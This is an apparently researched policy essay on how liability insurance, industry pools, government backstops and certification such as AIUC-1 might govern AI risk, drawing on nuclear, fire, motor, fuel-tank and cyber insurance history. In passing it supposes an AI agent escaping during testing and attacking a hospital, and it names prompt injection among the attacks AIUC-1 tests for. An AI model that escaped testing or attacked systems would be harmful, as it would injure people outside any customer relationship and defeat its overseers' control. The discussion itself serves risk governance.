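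Keeping layers of private coverage below the government's also preserves some incentive to prevent accidents. Reddy argues in a short essay on nuclear insurance that reactor owners monitor one another because each may have to pay for the others' accidents.

The liability cap is harder to defend, especially for a rich developer. Without a scheme, a developer with $5 billion could pay only $5 billion of the $30 billion loss. With the layered scheme, it would pay its $4 billion share of the pool and the victims would be fully compensated. But a developer with as much cash as Anthropic could have paid the whole loss. If the scheme capped its liability, it too would pay only $4 billion, apart from premiums and fees.

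*Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses an arrangement that avoids much of this problem, in which the rest of the industry pays only for losses that would otherwise bankrupt the responsible company. The rich developer would have to spend its own money first. Its rivals would probably prefer that, but poorer developers would benefit more from the arrangement than richer ones.

### Disputes over the trigger

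A backstop can fail if people disagree about whether the event it covers has happened. CSIS gives the example of the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. The insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which their policies excluded. Merck won on appeal in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

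Letting an official decide might be quicker, but the official may have reasons to avoid deciding. The Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as terrorism under the Act. Regulators also declined to classify Three Mile Island as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a classification that would have removed some of the defendants' legal defences.

CSIS wants Congress to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the total loss must be, and who certifies it. The kind of failure would be the hardest to define. If an attacker used an AI agent to find a weak password and then shut down a hospital by hand, a lawyer could argue either way about whether a model had failed.

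A scheme could avoid part of this dispute by covering any loss that exceeds a set size and for which a participating developer is legally liable. Price-Anderson's second layer works roughly this way, paying when liability from a nuclear accident exceeds the site's insurance. Courts would still have to decide whether the developer was liable, which could take years, so victims might need interim payments.

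### Reactors and software

An American regulator knows where every commercial reactor is and who owns it. Reddy adds that reactor designs are fairly stable and that investigators can trace the harm from an accident to the plant. AI models, by contrast, change often, and harm may involve a developer, a deployer and a criminal in three countries.

A scheme could deal with some of this by covering developers instead of every place where people use their models. There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, and they are easy to identify. Congress could also make the developer the only company that victims can sue for defined catastrophes, an option that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses. Victims would not have to work out which company in the supply chain was at fault, but the developer would pay for some mistakes by deployers unless it could recover the money from them.

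Models that anyone can download are the hardest case. Once a developer has released one, it can't withdraw the copies or stop people removing the safeguards. If the developer is based abroad, an American scheme may have no practical way to make it pay into the pool, even though Americans could be among the victims. The government would then have to choose between leaving those victims out of the scheme and charging the developers it can reach for harm caused by a rival's model.

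## How underwriting could change safety practice

A pool or a government backstop determines who pays after a disaster. Insurance might also prevent some disasters, if the price or conditions of a policy lead a company to take precautions it would otherwise skip. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident, which can make it more careless. The net regulatory effect of insurance is the harm prevented by the extra precautions minus the harm caused by the extra carelessness.

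### A developer that could not pay for the harm

Suppose a frontier developer has $10 billion in assets and a 2 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. Better security would cost $300 million a year and cut the chance to 1 percent. Society would avoid an average of $1 billion of harm a year, so the security is well worth its price.

But the developer can lose at most the $10 billion it owns. Halving the chance saves it 1 percent of that, or $100 million a year, so it doesn't spend the $300 million. This is the judgment-proof problem, in which a company with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it.

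Full insurance would make the developer account for the other $90 billion. The figures in the table apply if the developer is liable for all the harm, and they exclude the insurer's expenses and profit.

| | Yearly cost without the security | Yearly cost with it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $200 million | $400 million | Skip the security |
| Full cover, price reflects care | $2 billion | $1.3 billion | Pay for the security |
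| Full cover, price ignores care | $2 billion | $2.3 billion | Skip the security |

In the middle row, the security cuts the premium by $1 billion. The insurer doesn't have to measure care very accurately, since any discount above $300 million would be enough.

In the bottom row, the insurer can't observe the security and charges the same premium with or without it. Even the original $100 million incentive disappears, because the insurer now pays for everything. This is moral hazard, and it can leave society worse off than no insurance. Suppose the developer also has a $50 million precaution in place, and dropping it would raise the yearly chance of harm to 3 percent. An uninsured developer keeps the precaution because it saves them $100 million. If the developer is fully insured and the insurer can't see the precaution, keeping it saves the developer nothing. If the developer drops it, the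 average harm rises from $2 billion to $3 billion a year.

The developer in the table wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily, because going uninsured costs it $200 million a year and the cheapest insured option costs $1.3 billion. This kind of gap is the usual argument for making such insurance compulsory.

No insurer could sell $100 billion of cover. According to Trout, the largest liability policies run to the low billions, and a company that combines several might reach $20 billion at most. With a $20 billion policy, the security would save the developer 1 percent of $30 billion (the policy plus its own assets), or $300 million, which is exactly what the security costs. With the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly had, it would save $103 million, only $3 million more than with no insurance.

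The developer's owners may have more at stake than its assets. If investors value the company at $50 billion because they expect large profits, bankruptcy could cost the owners that whole amount, and halving the chance of bankruptcy would save them $500 million a year. They would then pay for the security without any insurance. But Trout also cites a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which companies that fear commercial failure more than lawsuits take even less care than their limited assets would suggest. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it could be one of these companies.

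### Safe and risky deployers at one price

Moral hazard concerns what a company does after it buys insurance. Adverse selection concerns which companies buy it.

Suppose 1,000 companies use similar AI agents. Half test their agents regularly and lose an average of $2,000 each a year. The other half don't test and lose an average of $10,000 each. Each company would pay up to $2,000 more than its average loss to avoid the risk of a bad year.

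An insurer that can't tell the companies apart has to charge them all $6,000. The careful companies will pay no more than $4,000, so they leave. The insurer now covers only careless companies and has to charge $10,000, which they accept. The careful companies go uninsured even though they would pay what it costs to cover them. A careless company that started testing would get no discount for it.

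An audit could solve this if it were cheap enough. Suppose the insurer charges $2,000 to any company that passes a $1,500 audit. A careful company buys the cover for $3,500 in total, and a careless one has a reason to start testing. If the audit cost $3,000, careful companies would have to pay $5,000 in total and would leave again. Compulsory insurance would keep them in the pool without an audit, but at $6,000 they would be paying for the careless companies' losses.

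Sometimes the more careful buyers are the ones who buy more insurance. Trout reports that people who buy more insurance against natural disasters also tend to take more precautions, apparently because they worry more. A nervous company might likewise both test its agent and insure it, while an overconfident one might do neither. But the Geneva Association found that firms with severe AI failures want more cover, which suggests that adverse selection, where riskier buyers seek more insurance, may matter more for AI.

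### What the insurer has to see

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives several reasons why insurers would try to reduce the risks they cover. Once an insurer has sold a policy at a fixed price, it keeps the money it would have paid on any claim it prevents. Lower risk also allows lower premiums, which attract customers, and large companies often want safety advice along with their cover.

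Insurers have several tools for reducing losses, and each requires different information.

| Tool | Example for an AI agent | What the insurer must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | The company pays the first $50,000 of each loss | The size of the loss |
| Risk-based price | Companies that test their agents pay less | Which companies test, and how much testing reduces losses |
| Required control | A person must approve payments above $1,000 | Whether the control exists and stays switched on |
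| Inspection | An expert attacks the agent every three months | The live system, its permissions and its logs |
| Refusal | No cover for an agent with unlimited access to bank accounts | Enough to recognise the worst applicants |
| Claims investigation | No payment if the company had removed the approval step | What happened before the loss |
| Safety research | The insurer funds software that catches duplicate payments | Which failures recur among its customers |

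A retention, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays itself, requires the least information, but it can't exceed what the policyholder can pay. A $10 billion retention would only restore the developer's original $100 million incentive. The law professors Abraham and Schwarcz argue that a retention is therefore just an absence of insurance. Trout partly agrees but thinks even a small retention can have an outsized effect. A manager who has to explain a $50,000 bill may check the agent more carefully, even if the insurer pays the other $950,000.

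Risk-based pricing requires the most of insurers, because they have to know how much each precaution reduces risk. Trout argues that even a crude price, based only on a company's size or how widely it deploys its AI, would discourage excessive activity. Suppose the developer doubled its activity and its yearly chance of disaster rose from 2 to 4 percent. Without insurance, its own expected payments would rise by $200 million, whereas a premium for full cover that tracked its activity would rise by $2 billion. That premium would give the developer good reason to reduce its activity, but no reason to do the same work more safely.

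Requiring controls is easier, since the insurer only has to know that a control usually helps. Specific questions are more useful to the insurer, because nearly every applicant will say yes to "Do you supervise your AI?" If the insurer asks which payments an AI agent can make without approval, it can check the answer against the agent's settings. Cowbell's underwriting partly takes this approach by considering how much authority an applicant's AI tools have.

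Refusing coverage can change an applicant's safety practices only if the applicant needs insurance and can't get it from a less strict insurer. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, argues that insurers' retreat from AI gives the industry a clear incentive to develop safety standards. That seems right if insurers will cover companies that meet the standards, but under a blanket exclusion, meeting them wouldn't get a company covered. Riedenstein also reports a warning from Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, that small European companies may lose out if insurers set the rules.

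Investigating a claim can't prevent the loss that led to it, but a company that expects an investigation may keep its controls switched on. If the investigation leads the insurer to refuse payment, victims can collect only from the company itself.

Safety research pays best for an insurer with a large share of the market. Suppose a $10 million project would cut claims across the industry by $30 million. An insurer with 80 percent of the market would save $24 million, so it would fund the project. An insurer with 20 percent would save only $6 million and would not fund it, because most of the benefit would go to its competitors.

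### When lawyers are cheaper than safety

A liability insurer wants to pay less in damages, and preventing harm is only one way to do that. The deployer in the earlier example has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $10 million of harm and, if it does, a 30 percent chance that a court finds it at fault. Its insurer therefore expects to pay $30,000 a year in damages.

Better testing might halve the chance of an accident. Lawyers might instead advise the deployer to put fewer of its doubts in writing, which could halve the chance that a court finds fault. Either measure would save the insurer $15,000, so if the legal advice costs less, the insurer has a financial reason to prefer it. But testing would also reduce the average harm by $50,000 a year. The legal advice would not reduce harm and might increase it, since engineers learn less from failures that nobody records.

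Under strict liability, testing would save the insurer $50,000, while advice on hiding fault would save almost nothing. This difference is Trout's main reason for wanting clear, no-fault liability for AI catastrophes. He also supports transparency laws, which make it harder to hide an incident.

A negligence rule has a further drawback if one insurer covers the whole industry. Courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with its competitors. The insurer would want every company to meet the usual standard, but it might resist research that raised the standard, because companies that fell short of it could then be sued.

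### Trout's framework

Trout combines these arguments into a two-part test. Insurance can improve on liability alone only if something already makes companies take too little care. If so, whether insurance does better depends on how hard the insurer works to offset moral hazard.

He finds several such distortions among frontier developers. The race for market share rewards capability more than safety. A developer pays for its own safety research, but rivals can copy the results. An AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage every developer's reputation, yet each would prefer the others to pay for preventing it. Some may expect the government to help after a disaster. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident about rare events, and the fastest developer may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

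An insurer wouldn't remove these pressures, but it could set a minimum standard for all its customers, whichever of them wins the race. It could also use their combined premiums to fund research, and it could lose its own money if a founder is too optimistic.

Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness was not the main problem. He asked whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt each developer, and found that it might bankrupt several start-ups but plainly not companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft. Anthropic was then a doubtful case, but by June 2026 it could have paid the sum several times over. However, Trout chose $20 billion because it was about the most that insurers could cover. A developer that could pay that much might still be unable to pay for a far larger catastrophe, and insurers could do little about the shortfall.

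He expects insurance to help least with harm to a product's own customers. A company whose chatbot gives bad advice loses business, so it already has some incentive to prevent that harm. But if an agent escapes during testing and attacks a hospital, the patients were never the developer's customers, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

The second part of the test concerns the risk, the buyer, the insurer and the market.

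| | Insurer likely to do more | Insurer likely to do less |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Rare, very large losses with clear liability | Small, frequent losses; harm that takes decades to appear; deliberate misuse by criminals |
| Buyer | A few large companies | Many small companies |
| Insurer | A mutual or a specialist | The buyer's own captive, or a general insurer |
| Market | One insurer covers most of the industry | Competitors can copy each other's safety work |

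People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, but the highest published limits for AI liability products are around $50 million. Those products mostly cover routine failures, and several insurers compete to sell them, so the framework predicts that they will have only a modest effect on safety. Trout thinks the larger benefits would require government intervention.

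Trout says he completed the research before he joined AIUC and that AIUC did not fund it. His conclusion also does little to promote AIUC's current business. The greater weakness is that his framework rests largely on economic theory and selected cases, and he doesn't estimate the size of any effect. Readers can use it to identify where insurance might help, but not to judge whether the benefit would exceed the cost.

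### AIUC-1

According to Trout, insurers can help with ordinary products by giving buyers a credible signal of quality. AIUC launched its AIUC-1 standard in 2025 with this aim, and it appears to be the first published standard tied to insurance for AI agents.

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the client's policies and technical safeguards, then helps close them. Next it tests the client's AI agent for hallucinations, data leaks, harmful output, unsafe use of tools and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions that hijack the agent. Finally, an outside auditor such as Schellman reviews the evidence and writes a report, and AIUC issues the certificate.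 According to Sensiba, another audit firm, the auditor must examine the live system's code, settings and logs.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, but it stays valid only if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Quarterly tests suit AI much better than an annual form because a vendor can replace the underlying model at any time. But an agent that changes the day after a test could still run for almost three months before its next one.

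A company that fails testing can't get the certificate, or the insurance that depends on it, until it fixes the problem. If a company that is already insured fails a quarterly test, the effect depends on the terms of its policy. If the certificate is a condition of cover, the company could lose its cover mid-year. If the insurer considers the result only at renewal, the company might pay nothing extra for up to nine months. For many vendors, losing a customer who insists on the certificate would cost more than a higher premium.

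In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to certify. A shop could certify the agent that answers questions and leave out the one that issues refunds. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors want repeat business.

Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would directly suffer losses on the agents it certifies. This is convincing to the extent that AIUC bears those losses itself. If other insurers bear most of them, AIUC mainly risks its commission and its reputation, and a lax certificate might not hurt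 either for years.

AIUC also helps clients close gaps, so it is partly judging its own advice. But if the advice works, the client has a safer agent, which is what regulation by insurance is supposed to achieve.

### Whether a certificate predicts fewer losses

AIUC co-founder Kvist compared the discount for certified agents to lower car insurance rates for airbags and anti-lock brakes, according to Fortune. Motor insurers can use decades of crash data to check how much those features reduce claims. To justify its discount in the same way, an AI insurer would need to show that certified agents lead to fewer or smaller claims.

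Insurers can't predict claims from test results alone. Even if an agent had passed all 5,835 of the tests that ElevenLabs reports, its true failure rate on such tests could still be as high as 0.05 percent, by the 3/*n* rule. ElevenLabs says it powers more than three million voice agents. If each had one conversation and failed at that rate, there would be about 1,500 failures. The real number could be much lower, because the tests try to provoke failures and most customers don't. The tests also don't measure how many failures would lead to a claim.

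Claims data would be better evidence of whether certification works, but the insurer would need a lot of it. Suppose 0.4 percent of uncertified companies make a claim each year, and certification halves that rate. An insurer would need nearly 12,000 policy-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. It could detect the difference sooner among larger companies that make claims more often.

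Even if certified companies have fewer claims, that wouldn't prove certification made them safer, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. An insurer can still fairly charge them less, whatever the reason for the difference. To show that the standard itself reduces harm, researchers could compare companies that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed, or follow the same companies before and after certification.

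Better incident records would help with both questions. In a paper for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC suggests classifying AI incidents by, among other things, the control that prevented or limited the loss. If a shop's approval rule stopped an AI agent from paying a supplier twice, the near miss would count as evidence that the rule works. Claims records leave out near misses because there is no loss to claim for.

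## What fire, motor, nuclear and cyber insurance show about insurers as regulators

AI insurers don't yet have the claims records to show that their standards prevent harm, so people who expect them to succeed often cite older kinds of insurance. Trout credits insurers with helping to spread fire prevention, electrical standards, safer cars and safer reactors. Insurers clearly worked on all four, but it is much harder to show that their work reduced accidents, because governments and engineers were usually working on the same dangers at the same time.

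### Fire and boilers

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had protected his mill against fire. The insurer refused because it charged all mills the same rate. Allen and other owners then founded a mutual, and similar ones followed. These factory mutuals inspected members' mills, told the owners what to fix and turned away mills they considered too dangerous. They returned unspent premiums to members, so each fire an owner prevented saved the whole group money.

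Later in the century the factory mutuals pressed their members to install automatic sprinklers. A sprinkler head is a valve on a water pipe that opens when a fire heats it. In early designs the heat melted solder that held the valve shut, and in many modern ones it bursts a glass bulb. Water therefore reaches a small fire quickly even if the building is empty, and only the heads near the fire open.

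Installers used different pipe sizes and spacing for sprinklers, which made it hard for an insurer to judge whether a system would work. In 1896 insurers' representatives founded the National Fire Protection Association to write a common standard. Insurers had also backed the electrical testing laboratory that William Merrill set up in Chicago in 1894, which became Underwriters Laboratories. Many insurers shared the laboratory's cost, so none had to pay alone for research that its competitors would use.

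The factory mutuals' low losses are weak evidence that the mutuals made mills safer, because they turned away the worst mills. There is better evidence that sprinklers made mills safer, since a sprinkler puts out a fire whatever the owner's reason for installing it. Insurers probably got mills to install sprinklers sooner by charging less for buildings that had them. Estimating how much sooner would require comparing these mills with similar ones whose premiums didn't depend on sprinklers.

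The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now the Munich Re subsidiary HSB, began in 1866, a year after exploding boilers destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* and killed more than 1,000 people. The company sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors looked inside boilers for corrosion and cracks, checked the safety valves, and could refuse cover until the owner made repairs. They could also test a boiler by filling it with cold water under pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak instead of exploding.

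Boiler explosions became much rarer in the twentieth century, but insurers were not the only reason. Massachusetts introduced boiler rules in 1907 after an explosion at a shoe factory killed dozens of people, American engineers published a national code in 1915, and manufacturers had better steel. Insurers' engineers helped write some of the rules, so the effects of insurance and regulation are even harder to separate.

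Trout's example of workplace insurance has the same weakness. American states made employers clearly liable for workers' injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. But the new laws also gave employers a reason to prevent injuries, whether or not an insurer inspected their factories.

### Crash tests and careless drivers

Motor insurers may have done more for safety by testing cars than by insuring drivers. Since 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has published ratings from a test in which 40 percent of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Engineers measure the damage to the passenger compartment and the forces on a dummy. In 2012 the institute added a harder test, in which only 25 percent of the front hits the barrier. Many cars did badly at first, and manufacturers redesigned them.

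These ratings work partly by influencing car buyers, who may reject a car with a poor rating even if it costs no more to insure. The institute can therefore put pressure on manufacturers without selling them a policy. An AI testing body could do the same to AI developers if customers understood and trusted its ratings.

Trout says that insurers' crash ratings and lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90 percent fall in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. He doesn't estimate how much they contributed, and better roads, seat belts, drink-driving laws and hospitals also helped. The federal government was publishing frontal crash results by 1979, before the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's 1995 ratings, although insurers had paid for some earlier crash research.

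Selling insurance to drivers may have had the opposite effect. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers American states from 1970 to 1998, when many of them made motor insurance compulsory. Simply comparing the number of insured drivers with the number of deaths could mislead, because people may buy more insurance where the roads are more dangerous. The researchers therefore looked at drivers who bought insurance because the law had changed, using the law as an "instrumental variable".

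Compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9 percent. According to Cohen and Dehejia, each one-point fall in that share led to about 2 percent more traffic deaths, which they attribute to moral hazard among newly insured drivers.

These two results imply that compulsory insurance should have raised deaths by about 5 percent. But Cohen and Dehejia also measured the laws' direct effect on deaths and found a small fall that was not statistically significant. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law. The 2 percent estimate was also no longer significant when they used only the years around each change, though this left them with a third of the data. The study is therefore good evidence that moral hazard can occur, but poor evidence that compulsory insurance increases deaths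 overall.

Studies of related rules also disagree. Cohen and Dehejia found that no-fault laws, which limit lawsuits between drivers, raised deaths by about 6 percent. But Trout reports that extensive research comparing no-fault states with others has found no conclusive evidence that no-fault states have more accidents. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, links higher minimums for compulsory cover to higher death rates.

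Close monitoring by insurers may make people drive much more safely. Trout cites a recent American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than other drivers, and they became 30 percent safer still under monitoring. An insurer would benefit from attracting safer drivers as well as from improving their driving, but only the improvement makes the roads safer.

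### Fuel tanks in three states

The best evidence that insurers can reduce accidents comes from underground fuel tanks, mostly at petrol stations. Corroding tanks can leak into drinking water. From 1988, American federal rules required owners to show they could pay for a leak, usually through private insurance or a state fund.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, which all created state funds in 1988 or 1989. A state fund typically charged about $100 per tank each year, whatever the tank's condition, and got most of its money from a fuel tax. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

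Private insurers charged much more to cover riskier tanks. In 2004, one insurer's annual premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for an old single-walled one. An owner replacing a tank could save more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value, by choosing a double-walled one, which cost at most about $3,000 more. In 1997, one insurer refused to cover a typical bare steel system from 1975.

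| State | Leaks per 100 sites each year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites each year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required better tanks by the end of 1998. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this additional decline amounts to about 3,200 leaks prevented over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per clean-up, the saving was about $400 million.

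The likely explanation is that Michigan's owners replaced or closed their most dangerous tanks sooner. Michigan did not simply close more petrol stations, because the share of sites still in use fell by almost the same amount there as in Illinois. Owners with private insurance also had little reason to hide leaks, since inspectors would probably find them later and the fine for not reporting a suspected leak was $11,000 a day.

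The size of the effect is less certain. Michigan started with more leaks and older tanks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by 46 percent, as Illinois's did, the rate would have been about 3.5 per 100 sites instead of 2.56. By that comparison, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks rather than 3,200. Because only Michigan changed its system, something else particular to the state could also have affected the result.

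The study also compares two kinds of insurance, with no uninsured owners. It shows that pricing by risk worked better than a flat fee, but not that insurance made petrol stations safer than they would have been without it. State funds may have been especially lax. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that funds didn't always use their power to limit payments to owners who broke the technical rules, partly because owners and legislators saw the money as an entitlement.

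Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) point out in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that small firms can escape fines after a leak by going bankrupt. An insurer that charges a higher annual premium for a bad tank makes the owner pay before it leaks.

### Nuclear inspectors

American reactor owners buy liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurers. ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and uses the results to calculate an "Engineering Rating Factor", which affects each plant's premium. ANI supervises plants much more closely than most insurers supervise the businesses they cover, but this did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

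After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant owners realised that one careless plant could damage the whole industry. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and grades their operators. They also founded a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which mainly covers damage to members' own plants. A plant owner must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect NEIL's premiums.

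INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but the government can act if that fails. Trout describes a case in which INPO forced out two top executives of a plant's owner by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke licences. A private inspector without a regulator to report to would have had less power over them.

Trout says that critical safety incidents at American reactors have fallen more than tenfold, "in no small part thanks to insurers". That seems plausible, given how much access the insurers have. But INPO, NEIL and stricter federal regulation all followed the same accident, so we can't tell from the fall in incidents how much each contributed.

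Reddy traces INPO partly to the owners' shared liability for accidents, but the Three Mile Island accident seems to have motivated the owners more. They had faced that liability since 1975, but Trout notes that they created no effective body to police themselves until after the accident.

Nuclear insurers seem to have judged the risk well with very little data. In the 1970s they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. According to Trout, the insurers' figure was roughly right.

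### How cyber insurance became a separate product

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their data. Customers could then sue, and insurers began to sell cover for the cost. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study that put a company's average legal costs after a data breach at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying people.

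Some companies tried to claim on their ordinary policies instead, because the wording did not mention data breaches. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) narrowed this silent cover in stages. In 2001 it revised its commercial general liability form to exclude electronic data from the definition of tangible property, and in 2014 it issued an exclusion for claims over data breaches. Businesses that wanted cover increasingly had to buy a cyber policy. AI exclusions have developed in the same way.

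To address silent cyber cover, Lloyd's ordered its insurers in July 2019 to state in every policy whether they covered or excluded cyber losses. The order applied to property policies from January 2020 and to other lines in stages. Insurers could comply by adding an exclusion, and the order set no security standards. Under a similar order for AI, policyholders would know whether their policies covered AI losses, but many of them might lose cover sooner.

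### Merck's claim for NotPetya

Merck's dispute with its insurers over the NotPetya attack shows how costly unclear policy wording can be. In June 2017 the malware, which had spread from Ukrainian accounting software, disabled more than 40,000 of the drug company's computers. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military. Merck claimed on its property insurance.

In *Merck v. ACE*, the insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government. They argued that a Russian malware attack on Ukraine qualified, even though the malware had reached Merck, a drug company in New Jersey. Merck answered that the exclusion applied only to armed conflict.

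A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in 2021, noting that insurers knew governments carried out cyberattacks and could have changed their policy wording, but had kept it much the same for many years. By the time an appeals court upheld the ruling, some insurers had settled, and about $700 million of the $1.4 billion claim remained in dispute.

The policyholder won more than six years after the attack. Insurers responded by rewriting their policies. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required separate cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. An insurer would therefore have a stronger argument against paying for a very large attack today, although it might still have to prove which government was responsible.

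These disputes over wording moved losses between companies and insurers. They did not make anyone's computers more secure.

### Ransomware and stricter demands

Insurers were surprised by a surge in 2019 and 2020 in ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. They then pressed customers harder to improve their security. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

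Insurers also began to require particular security controls. One was multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. Another was endpoint detection, which monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. Many insurers also asked for backups that an attacker could not reach, and some refused applicants without these controls.

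Requiring a security control can work even when the premium doesn't depend on security. Suppose a company has a 4 percent chance each year of a $1 million attack and bears the first $100,000 itself. A $12,000 upgrade would halve the chance, saving the company an average of $2,000 a year and its insurer $18,000. If the premium depends only on the company's revenue, the company has no financial reason to buy the upgrade. The insurer could change that by offering a discount of more than $10,000, or by refusing to insure the company without the upgrade, if the company needed the cover.

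A fixed list of controls gives a company no reason to do anything that isn't on the list. It also works only if the insurer can check that the company has the controls it claims. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy because the customer had said it used multi-factor authentication but, according to Travelers, used it only for its firewall. Travelers found this out only after a ransomware attack.

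### The case against cyber insurers

Schwarcz and Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, argue that insurers have helped companies cover the costs of cyberattacks but done little to prevent them. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss expanding the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would find out which security controls worked and reward companies for using them, much as fire insurers had with sprinklers.

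Most cyber insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry. They rely on long questionnaires, which can miss important details. For example, a company may truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff say that brokers and customers push for light assessments, and that insurers who assess companies more thoroughly may lose business to competitors.

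Legal advice can leave a cyber insurer with no record of what went wrong in an attack, even though it paid the claim. The insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. The lawyer may not want a written record of which controls were missing, because people suing the insured company could use it.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat these failures because companies often have no duty to report AI incidents and insurers would need scarce experts to assess the systems. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for visible and frequent losses, such as self-driving car crashes. They concede that accidental failures should in theory be easier to predict than deliberate attacks, but think AI changes too fast for this to help much.

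### The evidence in cyber insurers' favour

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, sometimes with help from cloud providers, and they broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection. He also points out that cyber insurance is profitable and that insurers have kept total claims under control relative to premiums.

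Those profits don't show that attacks became rarer or less harmful. An insurer can double its prices or exclude the largest attacks and make more money while its customers suffer as many attacks as before. Trout himself lists ransomware insurance among the kinds that may encourage criminals, because an attacker may expect an insured victim to pay.

In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with records of cyber claims. Companies that used automated tools to apply secure settings were nearly six times less likely to have had an incident. Companies that used multi-factor authentication, the control insurers are best known for demanding, were only about 1.4 times less likely to have had one, and only if they used it for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data. Companies that use good controls may be more careful in other ways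 too, so these figures probably overstate the effect of the controls themselves.

They also don't show how many companies adopted a control because of an insurer. Riedenstein writes that multi-factor authentication became common after insurers grew nervous about cyber risk in the 2010s. But software companies were also promoting it, and in 2021 the American government ordered its own agencies to use it. A better test would compare similar companies that renewed their policies just before and just after their insurer began requiring a control.

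Competition has since weakened insurers' position. Cyber premiums fell between 2023 and 2025 as insurers competed for customers, and in such a market a company that dislikes one insurer's demands can more easily find another. In 2026, Trout and CSIS differed on how much cyber insurers can see. Trout stressed continuous scanning, while CSIS said the market had matured over about 20 years without developing the infrastructure to verify customers' security. Both could be right, because a scan from outside can find an outdated server that faces the internet but usually can't show whether a company's backups work.

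Cyber insurers probably sped up the adoption of a few basic controls after 2020, but the evidence that they reduced the total harm from cyberattacks is weak. They became strict only after nearly two decades and a run of heavy losses, and AI insurers may also wait for large losses before they make serious demands.

### Ben-Shahar and Logue against Abraham and Schwarcz

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the general case for insurers as regulators in 2012. They argued that insurers act like regulators when they set standards and monitor customers, and like courts when they investigate who caused a loss.

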